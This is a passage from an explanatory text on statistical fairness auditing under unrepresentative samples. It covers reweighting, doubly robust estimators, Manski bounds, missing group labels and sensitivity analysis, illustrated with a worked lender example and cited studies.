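| Online | 100% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Branch | 33.3% | 25% | 80% | 6.7% | 15 |

The inverses are five times the earlier weights of 0.5 and 3. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so both pairs give the same selection rate. In terms of Meng's formula, the weights are meant to remove the correlation between inclusion and approval. According to *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, they do this by making weight times inclusion probability constant.

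An auditor usually can't see these steps, but can estimate the weights from a reference sample, a random sample of the target population that records the same features. Suppose the lender provides only the channel for 1,000 randomly chosen applications from group B. About 400 are online and 600 are from branches. The auditor combines this sample with the 1,000 audit records and weights each kind of application by the odds that it comes from the reference sample. The odds are 400 to 800, or 0.5, for online applications and 600 to 200, or 3, for branch applications. When there are many features, the auditor can estimate the odds using a method such as logistic regression. If the reference sample doesn't represent the target population, the weights will be wrong.

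The second approach is to model the outcome, which for a selection rate is the audited model's decision. The auditor uses the records to learn how to predict approval from the features, predicts it for every application in the target population, and averages the predictions. Elliott and Valliant note that this can be more precise than using inclusion weights alone. The approach works only if the relation between features and approval is the same in the missing applications as in the records.

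A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches:

estimate = average predicted rate in the target population + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the sample.

Suppose the auditor's outcome model wrongly predicts a 60% approval rate for every application from group B. The actual rates are 5 points higher online and 20 points lower at branches. With the correct weights, the correction is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 20 = −10 points, so the estimate is 50%, which is right. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the predicted rates average 50% across the target population. The actual and predicted rates match in each channel, so the correction is zero whatever the weights. If the auditor makes both mistakes, predicting 60% for every application and leaving the records unweighted, the correction is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 and the estimate stays at 60%.

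When both models are slightly wrong, the error in the combined estimate is the product of their errors. Suppose the outcome model predicts 44% for branch applications instead of 40%, and the weights give branches 54% of group B instead of 60%. The outcome model alone would give an estimate 2.4 points too high, and the weights alone would give one 1.5 points too high. The combined estimate is 50.24%, which is only 0.24 points too high (4 points × 0.06).

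In simulations from *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022), the doubly robust estimator was also unbiased when either model was right and biased when both were wrong. The researchers then tested a model for predicting lung cancer, using outcomes for 25,825 participants in a screening trial and features for 189 people from a national health survey. The trial participants were better educated and less racially diverse than other Americans eligible for screening. Weighting, the outcome model and the doubly robust estimator all gave much higher errors for the national population than the unweighted trial data did (0.052 for weighting and 0.049 for the other two, where 0 is a perfect score). The standard error of the weighting estimate was 53% larger than that of the outcome model estimate and 12% larger than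 that of the doubly robust estimate.

The two conditions still apply. A doubly robust estimator protects against a badly built model, but it does not correct for a missing feature that makes sampled and unsampled cases differ.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) applies double robustness to the demographic parity gap. The method's two models predict group membership and the outcome, but not inclusion in the sample, so it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The paper's simulations also show that when one of the two models is wrong, a 95% interval may not contain the true value 95% of the time, even if the estimate is sound.

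### When outcomes are missing too

When an auditor estimates error rates for a lender, the records don't match the target population, and they show repayment only for approved loans. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines two weights to correct for these problems. One adjusts for differences in features between the records and the target population. The other is the inverse of the probability of observing the outcome.

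This second weight requires outcomes for every kind of case, including some that the lender would normally refuse. Suppose the lender approves 100 of group B's 2,500 refused applications at random, and 50 of those borrowers repay. Each of the 100 represents 25 refused applicants, so an estimated 1,250 refused applicants would have repaid. If 2,250 of the normally approved applicants repay, the estimated true positive rate is 2,250 / 3,500 = 64%. Uncertainty about the refused applicants gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 69%.

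Ulichney and Coston tested their method on intensive-care records. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the main test they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly wrong, and multiplying the two weights also left significant bias. Their doubly robust version had the least bias at all three hospitals. In further simulations, they added an unrecorded factor that affected both the outcome and whether anyone observed it. Every method became more biased as that factor grew stronger, and also when people with the same features had different outcomes in the new population than in the original one.

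The method estimates a model's average error, not a disparity between groups. An auditor could apply it to each group and subtract one estimate from the other, but the smaller group would have fewer outcomes and a wider interval.

### Tests against known figures

Pollsters have checked weighted results from volunteers against reliable official figures. The most detailed test comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) uses more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up for online surveys, and compares their answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality federal surveys.

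The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The researchers tried raking, two more elaborate methods and several combinations, but none reduced the average error below 6 points. The best one removed about 30% of the original bias.

The choice of features mattered more than the method. Adding political features, such as party and voter registration, to the basic demographic ones removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while the complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The gain was largest where the features were closely related to the question. For questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights, 19.4 with demographic weights and 10.6 with political features added. For questions about personal finance, the extra features made the estimates slightly worse.

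Larger samples hardly improved the estimates. With raking on all the features, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

In 2021, Pew ran another comparison, with three opt-in samples and three panels recruited by random sampling, each with about 5,000 people. Pew Research Center (2023) applied the same weighting scheme to all six. The scheme used 12 variables, including internet use, religion and volunteering, according to Pew's slides on the study. The opt-in samples still had larger average errors than the panels across 27 benchmark questions. When Google tested its own survey product in 2019, weighting reduced the error by 10%, compared with 24% for Pew's samples.

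Some of the remaining error in these studies comes from inaccurate answers rather than selection. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that adjustment methods assume accurate answers, while commercial opt-in surveys contain many inaccurate ones. An auditor who reads decisions from a model's log avoids that problem. The auditor may also know all the model's inputs, whereas nobody has a complete list of what determines a person's vote. Weighting can therefore work better for a selection rate than for an opinion poll. But an auditor who can weight only on age, sex and region has no reason to expect better results than Pew got.

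### Several auditors with unequal query sets

Weights also matter when several auditors pool their results. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors, each with a private set of test cases, who shared only counts. The auditors tested whether the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labelled online comments as toxic more often when they mentioned one religious group than another. In the full collection, the model flagged 20.8% of 39,688 comments about Christians and 43.6% of 17,622 comments about Muslims, a disparity of −0.228.

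The auditors' sets differed in size and content. In one version of the experiment, every auditor drew 300 comments at random in each of 150 rounds and could draw the same comment again, so an auditor with a small set counted as much as one with a large set. Although every auditor was honest, the final combined estimate was −0.157, nearly a third smaller than the true disparity. When auditors could not reuse comments, the small sets ran out while the large ones kept contributing, and the final estimate matched the true disparity exactly.

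Equal weighting produced larger errors when the sets differed more. The error was at most 0.001 when they were nearly alike, 0.072 in the main setting and 0.117 when they differed most. In a comparison of comments about Black and white people, where the true disparity was −0.060, equal weighting moved the estimate inside the range of ±0.05 that the researchers treated as fair.

Weighting each auditor's rate for a group by that auditor's share of the group's cases gives the same result as adding up the counts from the full sets. Averaging the auditors' disparities doesn't work. If one auditor held all of the lender's online applications and another held all the branch applications, they would find disparities of 5 and 20 points. The average is 12.5 points, but the combined counts give the correct disparity of 15 points.

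Adding the counts recovers the disparity in the combined collection. Biswas and colleagues assume that this collection is the population the model serves. If the real users submit different comments, the auditors need a second set of weights, based on what those users submit.

### Where weighting breaks down

An empty cell has no cases to weight. If the lender's records contained no branch applications from group B, the weight would be 0.6 / 0, which is undefined. The auditor could limit the claim to online applications, where the disparity is 5 points, or calculate bounds for the rest. Merging the two channels would bring back the original error. An outcome model will still produce a figure for the empty cell, but only by extrapolating from other cells, and the output may not include a warning about this. Overlap can also fail without an obviously empty cell. Slides from a Washington Statistical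 Society seminar (WSS, 2015) note that some people would never volunteer for a survey. A model may assign them a small chance of inclusion when the true chance is zero.

A nearly empty cell produces extreme weights. Suppose group B's 1,000 records included only 10 branch applications. Each would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be 28. Changing the decision on one of those 10 applications would change group B's selection rate by 6 points. Analysts sometimes cap the weights to limit this. A cap of 20 would raise the effective sample size to about 87, but it would also move the expected selection rate from 50% to 56.7%, because branch applications would again be underweighted. Weighting on more features makes the first condition more plausible, but it also divides the sample into smaller cells, which makes extreme weights more likely.

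Weighting does not correct for causes of selection that nobody recorded. In the earlier example of branches that file on paper, the lender still wrongly passes the four-fifths rule after weighting by channel.

The weights also describe a population at a particular time. Suppose the lender closes branches and group B's online share rises from 40% to 70% next year. If the auditor updates the weights but keeps the old approval rates for each channel, group B's estimated selection rate rises to 57.5%. That estimate is right if the channel itself affects the decision. But if branch applicants have lower approval rates because of their finances, moving online won't change their finances, and the rate will stay at 50%. Reweighting can't distinguish these cases, but an auditor with access to the model could test whether the channel matters by submitting the same application through both.

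If the lender replaces its model, reweighting the old decisions won't give the new model's disparity. An auditor who kept the full applications can run them through the new model and reuse the weights, provided the mix of applicants hasn't changed.

### Wording a weighted estimate

An auditor who reports a weighted figure should name the target population, the features, the source of the totals and the assumption about the missing cases. For the lender:

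> We estimate that the disparity across the year's 20,000 applications was 15 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 20), with an impact ratio of 0.77 (0.70 to 0.84). We weighted 4,000 records to the lender's totals for each group and channel. We assumed that, within each group and channel, the model approved the missing applications as often as those in the records. The intervals do not account for error in this assumption.

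The auditor can also report how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the verdict. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) covers for prediction models. The records cover only 200 of group B's 3,000 branch applications, and the model approved 40% of those 200. If it approved 44% of the other 2,800 and the rest of the estimate is right, group B's selection rate would be 52.2% and the impact ratio would be just above 0.80.

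## Bounds on the disparity when part of the population is unseen

If the lender's records contained no branch applications, the auditor could not use weighting but could still narrow the range of possible disparities for the year. The online records show how the model treated half of group A's applications and 40% of group B's, and the approval rate at branches must lie between 0% and 100%. The economist Charles Manski has developed this kind of reasoning since 1989. The auditor reports every value of the disparity consistent with the data and stated assumptions, rather than a single estimate. The lowest and highest of these values are the bounds.

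### Bounds with nothing assumed

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the fact that a group's selection rate is an average of the rate among the cases the auditor can see and the rate among the rest. Only the second rate is unknown. Setting it to 0% and then to 100% gives

m × p ≤ selection rate ≤ m × p + (1 − p),

where m is the selection rate among the seen cases and p is their share of the group. The bounds are 1 − p apart, so their width equals the unseen share.

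Suppose the online records give the correct online approval rates, 70% for group A and 65% for group B.

- Group A: 0.5 × 70% = 35% if the model refused every branch application, and 35% + 50% = 85% if it approved every one
- Group B: 0.4 × 65% = 26% if it refused every one, and 26% + 60% = 86% if it approved every one

The disparity is lowest, at 35 − 86 = −51 points, when group A is at its minimum and group B is at its maximum. It is highest, at 85 − 26 = +59 points, in the opposite case. This range includes the true disparity of 15 points, but it also includes a large advantage for group B.

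### What an assumption adds

To narrow the range, the auditor has to assume something about the branches. Suppose each group's branch approval rate is no higher than its online rate and at most 25 points lower. Group A's branch rate is then between 45% and 70%, and group B's is between 40% and 65%.

- Group A: 35% + 0.5 × 45% = 57.5% at the lowest, and 35% + 0.5 × 70% = 70% at the highest
- Group B: 26% + 0.6 × 40% = 50% at the lowest, and 26% + 0.6 × 65% = 65% at the highest

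The disparity lies between 57.5 − 65 = −7.5 points and 70 − 50 = +20 points. If the auditor also assumes that the drop from online to branch is the same g points in both groups, the disparity is (70 − 0.5g) − (65 − 0.6g) = 5 + 0.1g.

| Assumption about branch approval rates | Disparity |
|---|---|
| None | −51 to +59 points |
| Up to 25 points below the online rate, never above it | −7.5 to +20 points |
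| The same, with an equal drop in both groups | 5 to 7.5 points |
| Equal to the online rate | 5 points |

The last two rows are wrong. In this example the drop is 10 points for group A and 25 for group B, so assuming an equal drop excludes the true disparity, and an auditor could not detect the mistake from the online records. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls the general problem the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

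Several kinds of evidence could support the 25-point limit. The lender might have branch totals from an earlier year when it used the same model. An auditor with access to the model could submit the same applications through both channels to measure the effect of the channel itself, but would also need figures on branch applicants' incomes and debts to see how they differ from online applicants. A small random sample of branch files would be better than any of these, because the auditor could use it to estimate the missing rates directly.

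*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses similar assumptions to evaluate a system that assigns reviewers to academic papers, where nobody knows how a review would have turned out for a pairing the system never made. It calculates bounds without any assumptions, and narrower bounds under two kinds of assumption. One of these, a Lipschitz assumption, limits how much outcomes can differ between similar cases.

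### Bounds and confidence intervals

A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but bounds show what would remain unknown even with unlimited data of the same kind. If the auditor had all 9,500 online applications, the bounds without any assumptions would still be −51 and +59.

When the bounds are estimated from a sample, the auditor also needs to allow for sampling error. Guido Imbens and Manski proposed doing this in 2004 by extending each bound outwards, a method that *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) describes as a standard tool. If the bounds are far apart, extending each by 1.64 standard errors is enough for 95% confidence, instead of the usual 1.96. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains that the true disparity can then be close to only one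 of the bounds, so the interval is likely to miss it in only one direction. If the bounds nearly meet, the interval could miss in either direction, and the multiplier may have to be larger. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that, as the sample grows, sampling error becomes negligible compared with the fixed width of the bounds.

Suppose the auditor has 2,400 randomly chosen online applications from group A and 800 from group B. Under the 25-point assumption, each bound has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the combined interval runs from −10.7 to +23.2. Sampling error widens the 27.5-point range by about 3 points at each end. The 95% confidence level holds only if the assumption about the branches is true.

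### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Bounds can also allow for missing group labels, as in the calculation by Gerchick and colleagues for New York's hiring audits. For a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and with x applicants whose group is unknown,

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

Both bounds assume that all x applicants belong to the group. The lower bound assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all. The researchers then divided both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group.

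Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and 40 more applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/140 = 32% to 85/140 = 61%. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.64, or women could have the higher selection rate.

Most of the audits that disclosed the number of missing labels reported ratios above 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the missing applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When they instead assumed the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% could. In the example, 20 of the 40 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 45/120 divided by 50%, or 0.75.

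The researchers call their bounds "demonstrative" because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They assumed this partly because it was the least restrictive assumption they considered, and partly because every alternative also showed that the ratios could differ considerably from the published ones. Their literature review suggested that missing applicants seldom resemble the known ones, so the 28% isn't a safe estimate either. The 70% also cannot apply to all the audits' groups at once, because the same 40 people cannot be all women and also all men.

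The bounds also hold the other groups' rates fixed, so they understate the worst case. If 30 of the 40 were women whom the tool rejected and 10 were men whom it selected, the ratio would be 0.63, slightly below the lower bound.

An auditor can narrow these bounds without new assumptions by counting how many of the unlabelled applicants the tool selected. If it selected 18 of the 40, it rejected 22. The women's rate is then at least 45/122 = 37%. With the men's rate again held fixed, the lowest ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

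Knowing why data are missing can also narrow the bounds. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, use information about the missing data to narrow them in a study of HIV in Malawi. Suppose that, of the 40 applicants with no recorded sex, 30 applied on a morning when the question failed to load and 10 declined to answer. The auditor could reasonably treat the 30 as similar to everyone else and apply the worst case only to the 10. The lowest ratio would then be just over 0.8.

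Sometimes the auditor has no race labels for applicants, only a proxy such as their neighbourhood. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows how to find every disparity consistent with two datasets, one that links the proxy to the model's decisions and another that links it to race. The bounds are narrower when the proxy predicts race better. Suppose the model approved 50 of 100 applicants from a neighbourhood. If 90 of the 100 belong to group B, then between 40 and 50 of the approvals went to group B, so its selection rate there is between 44% and 56%. If only 50 belong to group B, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

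### What to report when labels are missing

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that compare several ways of reducing a model's disparities and recommend one. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels in US census survey data from the methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed. Without that second figure, a reader would probably blame the missing labels for changes that are common even with complete labels.

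The rerun also drew different data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Tomar kept the full labels for measuring disparities, so the experiment shows how missing labels affect the choice of method, but not how uncertain they make the disparity.

Tomar proposes that an audit report should disclose nine things:

- the methods it compared, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that made identical predictions
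- how much the results vary between reruns, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others
- disparities for combined categories such as Black women, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is

The fifth and sixth items matter most for a measured disparity, because a reader needs them to calculate bounds or to judge an assumption about the missing people. Tomar's list doesn't include the bounds themselves, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish them.

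### How much selection would overturn a finding

To compute bounds, the auditor makes an assumption and works out which results are possible under it. The auditor used sensitivity analysis earlier to check the weighted estimate. That method starts with a result and finds how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn that result.

The calculation follows from a formula in Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. If the unseen cases make up a share q of a group and their selection rate differs from that of the seen cases by d, the group's overall rate is m + q × d. To find the difference that would bring the overall rate to some threshold t, the auditor solves for d:

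d = (t − m) / q.

In the original 4,000 records, the lender passed the four-fifths rule with selection rates of 68% for group A and 60% for group B. If group A's rate is right, the lender fails if group B's true rate is below 0.8 × 68% = 54.4%. The records contain a fifth of group B's applications, so q is 0.8 and d is (54.4 − 60) / 0.8 = −7 points. The lender therefore passes only if the model approved at least 53% of the 4,000 applications from group B that the auditor never saw. The model approved 1,900 of them, or 47.5%.

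The auditor can also express the result as the strength of selection. With an overall approval rate of 54.4%, group B would have 2,720 approved and 2,280 refused applications. The records contain 600 of the approved applications (22.1%) and 400 of the refused ones (17.5%), so approved applications would need to be only 1.26 times as likely as refused ones to reach the auditor. That is quite plausible, since the equivalent ratio in the Facebook vaccination survey was about 1.6. An auditor who had done this calculation would have had good reason not to report a pass, even without the channel totals.

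### The worst subpopulation of a given size

An auditor may not know how the target population differs from the sample, only that it can't differ without limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate how badly a model performs on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data:

W(α) = the highest average of μ(Z) over any subpopulation with a share of at least α.

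Z stands for the features that define subpopulations, such as age or channel, and μ(Z) is the model's average error for cases with those features. To find W(α), the auditor ranks the cases by μ(Z) and averages μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases where it is highest, without having to name the disadvantaged groups in advance.

The method also gives bounds on a selection rate if μ(Z) is the refusal rate. Suppose the auditor has the original records but no channel totals, and assumes that no kind of application's share of its group is more than three times as large over the full year as in the records. The full-year mix then corresponds to a subpopulation that makes up at least a third of the group's records. For group B, the worst third consists of all 200 branch records and 133 online ones, with an approval rate of 50%. The best third is entirely online, with a rate of 65%. The same calculation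 for group A gives 64% and 70%. The disparity therefore lies between 64 − 65 = −1 and 70 − 50 = +20 points.

If the auditor can't choose α, Li and colleagues suggest setting a maximum acceptable error and finding the smallest α at which W(α) stays within it. A smaller value means a more reliable model. In group B's records, the refusal rate is at most 45% in every subpopulation defined by channel that contains at least half the records.

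Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the error was up to six times the average. They also compared four satellite-image classifiers that were all about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. One had the best worst-case performance on those images, and it was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% correct compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, it got 38% right and the others 31% to 33%.

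The method covers only mixtures of cases that are in the data. If the records contained only online applications, every subpopulation would too, and W(α) would give no information about branch applications.

### Whether wide bounds are any use

Statisticians have long complained that such bounds are too wide to guide a decision. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case calculation for survey non-response, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting values were too large to be useful, as Manski recounts. Jiang and Ding also say that bounds without further assumptions are often too wide to be informative.

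An election poll shows how much uncertainty non-response can add. In mid-2024, a New York Times/Siena College poll reached 1,532 voters, with a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski calculated a total margin that combines sampling error with the largest possible bias from non-response. Assuming nothing about the people who didn't respond, they estimated Trump's support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that support among non-respondents was 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents, they estimated it at 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The total margin is a typical error in the worst case, not a 95% margin, and on that scale the conventional margin would be about 1.3 points.

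The objection holds for audits in which at least half of each group is unseen, which is a common situation. Bounds computed without assumptions about the unseen cases then cannot show which group has the higher selection rate, however large the disparity among the seen cases.

Manski replies that the width of the bounds is itself a finding. In the lender's table, the data alone allow a disparity anywhere from −51 to +59 points, so an auditor who reports 5 points gets almost all of that precision from an assumption about branches. Readers who disagree about the assumption can still agree on the first row, and can see how much each further assumption reduces the credibility of the result.

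A regulator can also make a decision without settling on one value. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a full inspection of the lender costs as much as the harm from a 5-point disparity, and would end any disparity it found. Under the 25-point assumption, the maximum regret from inspecting is equivalent to 5 points of disparity, which occurs if there is no disparity. The maximum regret from doing nothing is 20 − 5 = 15 points, so the regulator should inspect.

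Without any assumptions, though, a regulator following this rule would inspect almost every lender with no branch records, so the rule can't help the regulator decide where to go first. The useful bounds will often be those in the middle of the table, which rest on an assumption that someone can check. The assumption-free bounds should still appear beside them, since they show how much depends on that check.

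Even very wide bounds can settle some questions. If the lender advertised that it approves nine in ten applicants from each group, the online records alone would refute the claim, because the groups' approval rates could not exceed 85% and 86% even if the lender had approved every branch application. In the New York audits, 30% of the impact ratios stayed at or above 0.8 even when Gerchick and colleagues assigned every missing applicant to the group in question and assumed the tool had rejected them all.

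Bounds can also show that a lender fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose an auditor of another lender has 90% of each group's applications, and the approval rates in that sample are 70% for group A and 40% for group B. Across all applications, group A's rate is between 63% and 73%, and group B's is between 36% and 46%. The disparity is therefore between 17 and 37 points. The impact ratio is at most 46 / 63 = 0.73, so the lender fails the rule however the missing applications were decided.
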